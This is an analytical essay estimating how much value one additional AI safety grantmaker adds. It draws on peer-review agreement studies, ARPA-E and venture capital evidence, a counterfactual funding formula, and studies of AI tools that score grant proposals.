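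Disagreement matters less when a funder averages several opinions. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports that agreement between reviewers ranged from 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, on a scale where 1 means that differences between proposals explain all the variation in scores. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three independent reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has 0.81. By the same reasoning, Coefficient Giving probably made each grant depend more on who investigated it when it cut its usual sign-off to one person besides the investigator.

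An investigator who spends two weeks talking to an applicant's former colleagues may be more reliable than a professor who spends an afternoon reading 12 pages, but there is little evidence on how much a reviewer's background or method helps. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked at 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and tested factors including the reviewers' experience, their expertise and the depth of the review. Most of the effects it found were small.

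Discussing proposals doesn't make different panels agree, either. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After they discussed the proposals in panels, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

This is probably the most useful finding here on replaceability. Agreement among colleagues in one office doesn't show that their verdict was obvious or that another organisation would reach it.

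### Different grants are not always better grants

Two grantmakers can choose different proposals and still do equally well, so a difference in their choices doesn't show that it matters who has the job. Suppose a funder has 40 plausible proposals and money for 20. Half of the 40 are strong and worth 10 each, and half are weak and worth 2 each. One staff member can't tell strong from weak and picks at random. The table compares him with three possible colleagues.

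| The colleague's 20 choices | Grants in common with the random picker | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 15 strong, 5 weak | 10 | 160 |
| 10 strong, 10 weak | 10 | 120 |
| 5 strong, 15 weak | 10 | 80 |

The random picker's choices are worth 120 on average. Replacing him with any of his colleagues changes half of the grants, so ten applicants lose their funding and ten others gain it because of the change of staff. The replacement could raise the value of the grants by a third, leave it unchanged, or lower it by a third, even though the amount of disagreement is the same in each case.

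A study of disagreement therefore can't distinguish a skilled grantmaker from a merely eccentric one. Telling them apart requires finding out what happened to the projects they disagreed on, which science agencies have trouble doing. *Registered report protocol*, which set out the plan for the Norwegian study, cites a literature review that found peer review to be "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The protocol also points out that some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers with different expertise notice different things.

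Reviewers' predictions may look poor partly because researchers can study the results of funded projects only. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* examines grants that the NIH had funded, which had already passed a demanding review. Scores could be bad at ranking the top tenth of proposals and still be very good at screening out the bottom half. Much of a grantmaker's ordinary usefulness may come from rejecting bad projects, which is also the part of the job that a replacement could most easily do.

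### Officers who overrule the reviewers

Some programmes let a single official depart from the reviewers' ranking, so researchers can test whether individual judgement improves on a committee's. Ginther and Heggeness studied a prestigious NIH fellowship for scientists in training, where staff often use this freedom. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?*, an earlier conference paper on the fellowship, explains the comparison between fellows who won on their ranking and those whom staff chose at their own discretion. The outcome measured was who later ran NIH-funded research.

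The reviewers did better. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review predicts good science and later independence more closely than discretion does.

The result casts doubt on experienced funders' ability to spot talent, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. If staff choose applicants from lower down the list, their choices will tend to do worse on average than the people at the top, even when the staff have chosen well. A better test would compare the applicants an officer raised with the ones she passed over to make room for them. NIH officers also have to consider their institute's research priorities, so one of them might knowingly pick a slightly weaker candidate in a neglected subject. An AI safety grantmaker who funds the only person working on a problem is doing something similar.

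Results from the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a US agency that funds risky energy technology, are more favourable to individual judgement. Its programme directors see outside reviewers' assessments but don't have to follow them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) used the agency's internal records and found that directors tend to fund proposals that divide the reviewers, and seem to prefer those that reviewers call "creative". These choices didn't significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance.

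That does not show that the directors chose better. Failing to find a significant loss doesn't prove there was none, and an unusual energy technology may take 20 years to show results. Rejected proposals also have no project performance to compare. Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney is an investor at a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded, which gives him some reason to think well of the agency. They do show convincingly that directors build a different portfolio from the one reviewers' average scores would produce. An average score counts against a proposal that one expert loves and another hates, but a single director can still fund it.

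ARPA-E is also the closest parallel to active grantmaking. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe how such agencies let directors design whole programmes as well as select and manage projects. A director decides what to ask for before anyone applies, much as Cotra did with her benchmarks. *Know when to fold 'em (2020)* adds that ARPA-E staff can end a project early, shrink it, or give it more money or time. A director whose first choices are no better than a committee's might still get better results from the same money by ending failing projects sooner.

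Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits research with a clear mission, on early-stage technologies, in fields where good ideas don't reliably get funded. AI safety fits that description fairly well. But they are arguing about where directors should be useful, not measuring how useful they have been. The directors also get comments from expert reviewers before choosing proposals, which many grantmakers don't.

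Grantmakers who are given discretion may not use it. The US National Science Foundation once let its officers spend up to 5% of its funds on exploratory grants without the normal peer review. According to the Good Science Project, an evaluation judged the grants highly successful, but officers spent only about 0.6% of the operating budget on them. Perhaps they were short of time, or didn't want to answer for an odd grant that failed. An AI safety funder could likewise hire people with excellent taste and still get conventional grants if it made unusual ones tiring to defend.

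### When venture capitalists change firms

A venture capital investor may succeed because of personal skill or because of their firm's reputation and advisers. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Is a VC Partnership Greater Than the Sum of Its Partners?*, tried to separate these explanations by tracking individual partners' investments as they moved between firms. Good results that continue at a new firm are probably due to the partner's own ability, but the old firm deserves more of the credit if her results fall to the new firm's usual level.

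"Is a VC Partnership Greater Than the Sum of Its Partners?" found differences in skill even between partners investing at the same firm at the same time. It estimated that the partner was two to five times as important as the firm in explaining how investments performed.

This is the best evidence from any neighbouring field that the person deciding can matter more than the institution, and it measures results, which the studies of reviewers can't do. But the ratio doesn't show how much the partner or the firm matters overall. If the firm explained 3% of the variation in how investments turn out and the partner explained 12%, the partner would matter four times as much as the firm, but 85% of the variation would still come from something else, such as the company, the market or luck.

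Some apparent skill may also come from the field people invest in. A venture capitalist who happened to specialise in software before it boomed could have a run of successes without being better than others at choosing companies. An AI safety grantmaker who moved into AI evaluations in 2022 might look farsighted for the same reason, although choosing a subject early can be a skill too.

High returns also don't show that an investor had counterfactual impact. A venture capital partner can do very well by persuading excellent founders to take her firm's money when three other firms are offering it. Her investors gain a lot, but the company would have existed without her. Similarly, a grantmaker with famous grantees may have backed projects that others would have funded, and her record could look better than that of a colleague who kept two obscure and moderately useful projects alive.

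Venture capital partners also get feedback that grantmakers don't. The companies they fund go bankrupt or sell for a known price, and investors can refuse to back a partner who keeps losing their money. The partners who remain may be more capable than grantmakers, or may have learned more. But this selection should also leave partners more alike, so ability could vary more among grantmakers, who don't face it. Data on venture capital can't show which effect is stronger.

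A similar study of AI safety would need grantmakers who had worked for more than one funder. A few have, including Hazell, but their grants have no sale price, so researchers would first have to agree on which grants had succeeded.

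## Estimating the marginal value of a funding role

AI safety has no data comparable to venture capital's, so a funder has to estimate what one more grantmaker adds, partly from guesses. GiveWell has made similar estimates in global health for years. For a programme that gives people preventive malaria drugs, GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It assumes that the money such a funder saved would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. The programme is estimated to be about 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto, but only 11 times in Togo. Most of that gap comes from the difference in what other funders would do, since raising the chance in Sokoto from 20% to 65% would by itself reduce its figure from 30 to about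 16.

When a reader asked where the 20% came from, a GiveWell employee answered that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". Estimating the marginal value of an AI safety grantmaker requires even more guesses, because she may duplicate her colleagues' work as well as other funders' grants, and her employer may have money it can't spend without her.

### From $30 million to $1.8 million

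The $30 million in the example below is the amount of money Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, expected a new hire to move in a year. The other numbers are illustrative. A dollar of value means the good done by a typical dollar of her grants this year.

Suppose a grantmaker gives out $30 million, but her team would have given out only $15 million less without her because colleagues would have given out the rest. The estimate should measure this change in the team's total, not the share of her projects that colleagues would have funded. It should also account for grants her manager doesn't make while training her.

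Other funders would have covered 40% of the remaining $15 million, or $6 million. That leaves $9 million for projects that nobody would otherwise have funded this year.

If her employer would otherwise never have spent that money, the gain is $9 million of grants. If it would have spent the money a year later on grants worth 20% less, the gain is 20% of the $9 million, or $1.8 million. Muehlhauser's claim is about a one-year delay, so it supports the smaller figure.

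The other funders also still have their $6 million. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) counts other people's money at the value of its next-best use. By that rule, if the $6 million does 80% as much good on the other funders' next-best projects, it adds $4.8 million of value. But her employer has spent $6 million of its own, which it would otherwise have had next year, when it would also have been worth $4.8 million. The two amounts cancel, so the gain stays at $1.8 million.

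In a model from Founders Pledge, which advises donors, funders who agree about every opportunity act like one funder with a shared budget, so it makes no difference which of them pays. Real funders agree less. If the other funders' next-best projects did only half as much good as hers, their freed money would add $3 million while her employer still gave up $4.8 million, and the gain would disappear.

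The calculation reduces to one line:

**gain = K × [w − p(1 − m)]**

K is the extra money her employer pays out this year because of her ($15 million), and w is the share of value lost by waiting (0.2). As in the earlier formula for shared funding, p is the chance that another funder would have paid (0.4). The value of each dollar that funder saves, compared with a dollar of her grants, is m (0.8). If her employer would never have spent the money, w is 1 and the gain is $13.8 million, which is the $9 million plus the other funders' $4.8 million.

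### Advice, founders and mistakes

Hazell guesses that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on work other than making grants. Some of this work can make existing grants more useful. Alex Lawsen, a grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours that he had done a fair amount of headhunting, especially for board members. Other grantmakers have found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive and media training for a researcher whose work was attracting journalists.

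If her advice makes the work she funds 2% more valuable than a colleague's advice would have, it adds $0.6 million across the $30 million. Recruiting could add much more, but less reliably. Suppose she has a one in ten chance each year of finding a founder whose $5 million project does twice as much good per dollar as her usual grants, after subtracting the value of the founder's previous work. That adds another $0.5 million on average, bringing the total to $2.9 million.

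Harmful grants reduce the value she adds. 80,000 Hours has heard from grantmakers who regret funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash, or poor research that discredited a promising approach. Suppose 2.5% of the $9 million goes to harmful projects, and each of those dollars does three times as much harm as an ordinary dollar does good. The field loses the good those dollars would have done and also suffers the harm, a total loss of $0.9 million, which reduces her added value to $2 million. If 8% went to harmful projects, the loss would cancel all the value she added. This estimate is a little harsh, because it assumes that none of the grants her employer would otherwise have made next year would be harmful.

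The last step is to subtract what she would have achieved in another job, minus what her replacement there would have achieved. If her grantmaking is worth $2 million and the field would need $1 million of extra grants to make up for losing her research, her net contribution as a grantmaker is $1 million. If the field would need $3 million, she should stay in research.

### Which guesses matter

The table changes one input at a time and shows the gain from money alone, before advice, harm and her other options.

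| Input | Original value | Less favourable value | Gain | More favourable value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money she moves | $30m | $10m | $0.6m | $100m | $6.0m |
| Share colleagues would have moved | 50% | 80% | $0.7m | 20% | $2.9m |
| Share of the rest other funders would have paid for | 40% | 70% | $0.9m | 10% | $2.7m |
| Value of each dollar other funders save | $0.80 | $0.50 | $0 | $1.00 | $3.0m |
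| Value lost by waiting | 20% | 5% | −$0.5m | 50% | $6.3m |

The loss from waiting affects the answer most, even without the extreme case in which the money is never spent, and it is also the input with the least evidence. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years might put the loss at 50%, and someone who expects it in 2050 might put the loss at 5%. At 5%, the gain is slightly negative because the grantmaker's employer could have used its money almost as well next year, while the other funders have to spend theirs on weaker projects now.

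The amount of money moved has nearly as large an effect, but a funder can look it up. On its own it is a poor guide, because the people who move the most money often handle large renewals that someone else would have approved. If a grantmaker moves $100 million and colleagues would have moved 85% of it, the gain is $1.8 million, the same as in the original $30 million example.

Judging staff by dollars moved could therefore push them towards the wrong work. A grantmaker who spends a week approving a $25 million renewal will look far more productive than one who spends six months helping to start a $2 million organisation. But if a colleague would have approved the renewal a month later, the first grantmaker has added only about $0.4 million in value, even if delay reduces the grant's value by 20% a year. If nobody else would have started the new organisation, the second may have added most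 of the $2 million.

### When money is the limit

When a small fund already spends its whole budget every year, hiring a grantmaker doesn't increase the total it gives. Suppose the budget is $2 million and a new grantmaker handles $500,000 of it. Her money moved is $500,000, but without her the fund would have given the same amount to other applicants. Her value depends on how much better her grants are than the ones the fund would otherwise have made.

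If a grantmaker makes all of a fund's grants 10% more valuable and her $150,000 salary comes out of its $2 million budget, the remaining $1.85 million does as much good as $2.035 million would have done without her. She has added the equivalent of $35,000 in grants. If she improved the grants by less than about 8%, the fund would do better without her.

When a fund is short of money, hiring another grantmaker leaves less for projects it already wants to support. Long-Term Future Fund managers published examples in 2023 of grants they had narrowly refused for lack of money. *The grant decision boundary*, a later list from the fund, told donors that extra money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. For a fund in this position, someone who brings in $500,000 of new donations is probably worth much more than another person to read applications.

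Few funds are limited only by money or only by their capacity to evaluate applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports on a grants programme run through Scott Alexander's blog. The programme received 654 applications on many subjects and funded 42. It turned some down because it didn't have enough money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth. Another evaluator would have helped with the second group, but funding any of those applications would have left less money for others.

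### A year of grants or a year of research

Hazell suggests that anyone choosing between grantmaking and direct work estimate what they could make happen with $10 million to $30 million and a year to think of projects, assess founders and publish calls for proposals. Hazell then suggests they subtract what would have happened anyway and compare the result with what they would produce in a year as a researcher or policy specialist.

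The estimate above credits the grantmaker with only $2 million, which pays for ten people for a year at $200,000 each. The full $30 million would pay for 150, but comparing one researcher with that number overstates the grantmaker's effect. At the bottom of Hazell's range, if the credited amount shrinks in proportion, it pays for a little over three.

Even ten typical researchers may be too high an estimate of what the $2 million is worth, because it assumes the extra grants do as much good as typical ones. When money is plentiful, they probably do less. If they do a quarter as much good, $2 million is worth two and a half typical researchers. A researcher three times as productive as the typical grantee would then do more good by staying in research, if the field couldn't replace her. Plentiful money makes grantmakers scarce, but it also makes each extra dollar less valuable compared with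 a good researcher, and people who compare the two jobs in dollars can easily miss this.

Hazell accepts that most people in AI safety should do direct work, and thinks that founding and expanding very ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking. He claims that people who know the field well underrate grantmaking, which could be true even if grantmaking is the best choice for only a few of them.

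Personal fit can matter more than any of these averages. If someone's grants are 10% better than those her colleagues would have made, across all $30 million, she adds another $3 million. If they are 10% worse, she subtracts $3 million, and her total falls from $2 million to −$1 million. The effect is large because it also applies to the half of the money that colleagues would have moved without her. It would be smaller if much of her portfolio consisted of obvious renewals.

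A brilliant researcher may have no advantage as a grantmaker. Grantmakers have to learn new subjects quickly, judge people as well as ideas, and tell grantees clearly when they are doing badly. 80,000 Hours says the job won't suit someone who prefers to stay with one problem until it is solved, as many of the best researchers probably do. A less original researcher who is an excellent judge of people might rank grantmaking above research.

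How much money a grantmaker moves also depends on her employer. 80,000 Hours thinks a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient Giving probably won't move $30 million, though a few million can still pay dozens of people for several years.

### How a funder could check its guesses

Before each decision, a grantmaker could write down how likely the project is to get the money without her, and how soon. She can check these forecasts only for the projects she turns down. If she gave each of 20 rejected projects a 40% chance of finding money within a year, and 14 (70%) found it, she has been underestimating how often other funders would support them. The chance may be even higher for the projects she funds, because other funders would presumably find those more attractive.

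GiveWell has occasionally checked whether programmes it decided not to fund went ahead anyway. It also analysed bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded, and found that other funders covered some of them. Partly for that reason, it estimated in 2018 that a marginal distribution had about a 40% chance of going unfunded without the foundation, compared with about 70% for a malaria drug programme. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) describes a wider effort to check past grants, led by a team whose job includes criticising GiveWell's own research.

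AI safety funders could collect similar information with little effort. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of AI safety projects that would show how long each project's money will last and which other funders it has applied to. The site asks applicants to its first grant round, announced in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, to update their pages if they receive money elsewhere during the round. Decisions were due by 28 July, so these updates will miss applicants who find another funder after the round ends. Successful applicants also promise brief public updates every quarter, but the same updates from refused applicants would be more useful for estimating a funder's marginal value.

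A year after rejecting applicants, a funder should survey a random sample of them and follow up with those who don't reply. Applicants who have left the field are probably the least likely to answer, and they are the ones the funder most needs to hear from.

A grantmaker could test the claim that staffing limits how much it funds by logging the proposals it drops for lack of time. For each one, it would record the amount requested, a quick guess at its quality and when somebody eventually read it. If promising unread proposals total $4 million while $100 million is unspent, one more person to read applications can add at most $4 million in grants, and spending the rest would require new projects.

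The most reliable test would be to choose at random among borderline applications. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) reports that some research funders already do this for proposals that pass a quality threshold. If 90% of funded projects and 50% of refused ones went ahead, about 20 projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of some rarer later success would need far more. Choosing at random should also do little to lower the quality of funded projects, since the funder has already judged the borderline ones to be about equally good.

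Awarding grants by lottery measures the effect of a grant, not the effect of a grantmaker. To measure what extra staff time adds, a funder could randomly choose half of its backlog to investigate now and leave the rest for six months. It could then compare how many projects in each half had started, found other money or given up. The funder would have to exclude urgent proposals, so the result would probably understate the harm from delay.

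### Success with a grant and success because of it

Forecasts of a project's chance of success can mislead a funder if they don't include its chance without the grant. Suppose one team has an 80% chance of success with a grant and 76% without it, while another has a 30% chance with a grant and 5% without it. The first team is much more likely to succeed, but the grant adds only 4 percentage points to its chance, compared with 25 points for the second team. If the two successes would be equally valuable and the grants cost the same, funding the second team is the better choice.

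A demanding funder's approval is evidence that a project is good, so a forecaster should raise the project's estimated chance of success even before the money arrives. That increase isn't an effect of the grant. To estimate the grant's effect, the forecaster should keep the project, its people and the evidence of its quality the same, and vary only whether this funder pays. Other donors must be free to respond in both cases, or the forecast will assume that any project this funder refuses gets no money.

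### More money

If funding grows faster than staff, grants take longer to make. When money loses 20% of its value each year, a two-year delay loses 36% and a three-year delay loses 49%. With the other inputs unchanged, the gain from the role rises from $1.8 million for a one-year delay to $4.2 million for two years and $6.1 million for three.

One sign of this growth is that Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, to over $200 million. 80,000 Hours says other major funders have also told it that a shortage of staff limits their giving, and it thinks even doubling the field's 2026 total would require dozens more grantmakers.

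But new donors also provide replacement funding. If the delay were two years and other funders would have paid for 70% of the remaining projects instead of 40%, the gain would be $3.3 million, not $4.2 million. More money also doesn't create more founders. One commenter on the $1 million round wrote that there already seemed to be more funding than great applicants. If so, another grantmaker's value depends mostly on whether she can recruit people, a factor the $1.8 million figure doesn't include.

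### More trained grantmakers

New training schemes could instead reduce her gain, because colleagues with more time would move more of the money without her. If the share they would move without her rose from 50% to 80%, her gain would fall to about $0.7 million.

MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises places for fellows to work as junior grantmakers on the technical team, where they will help lead investigations and plan new projects, including new organisations. The grantmaking.ai round set aside $100,000 of its $1 million for the best commenters to give away, and Brooks hopes that people who write good public reviews will go on to manage larger budgets. Peter Slattery, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, suggested recruiting people with excellent forecasting records.

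These schemes are still too small to change the estimate much. Trainees also take up experienced grantmakers' time before they save any, so the schemes could make the shortage slightly worse at first.

### AI tools that do part of the investigation

Coefficient Giving's staff already use AI for parts of the job. Webster (2026), in *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, describes a tool from the farm animal welfare team that gathers information about a grant, drafts the write-up and prepares the grantmaker for her team lead's questions. Another tool turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness calculation, which an investigator then has to check. A biosecurity researcher reports working five to ten times as fast with teams of AI agents.

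That is one person's estimate of his own speed, and he writes research reports, which are only one part of grantmaking. Webster warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text. Manifund has also built a tool that searches the web for evidence on points such as a team's expertise, then scores the proposal. *Announcing Manival* describes the tool as a few weeks' work that still needs feedback.

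The best evidence on AI scoring of grant applications comes from ordinary science funding. Thelwall and colleagues had six AI models score 2,267 British applications and compared the rankings with those of the original reviewers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The best model's agreement with an individual reviewer averaged 0.19, slightly below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its agreement with members of the final panels was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between two panel members. They suggest using AI to find the weakest proposals or replace one reviewer, but not to replace the panel.

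*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI notices particular faults by planting flaws, such as inflated budgets and unrealistic timetables, in six real proposals. The AI reviewers easily found problems of fit but missed most problems of clarity. They did best when they read a proposal section by section. A simulated panel of five reviewers with different personalities did no better than a single reading. Experienced human reviewers thought most of the AI's comments were valid but focused too much on compliance and too little on the proposal as a whole.

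Both studies used fairly small models that could run offline, to keep the proposals confidential, so stronger models might do better. But neither study tested the conversations with former colleagues and neutral experts that AI safety grantmakers rely on. A model that agrees with reviewers may also make the same mistakes.

For now, AI seems most useful for screening out obviously weak proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes a cautious version of this at the Spanish funder La Caixa. AI picks out the lowest-scoring proposals, and two human experts read each of them quickly. La Caixa rejects a proposal without a full review only if both experts also judge it weak. An AI safety funder would need to be especially careful with unusual proposals, which might get low ratings from the AI and both experts.

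Better tools could make another grantmaker either more or less valuable. Suppose the tools let everyone on the team move twice as much money, so that she moves $60 million. If her colleagues would still have moved only half of that without her, her gain doubles from $1.8 million to $3.6 million. If the tools let her colleagues clear most of the backlog, and they would have moved 80% of her $60 million without her, her gain falls to $1.4 million because there is less work that only she has time to do.

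Applicants can use AI too. Thorne and colleagues report that the number of competitive applications to the UK's main public research funder has nearly doubled since 2017, while the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%. AI can't explain the early part of that rise, but it makes a plausible proposal much easier to write. If AI safety funders receive three times as many applications and tools halve the time needed to read each one, their grantmakers will still spend 50% more time reading than they do now.
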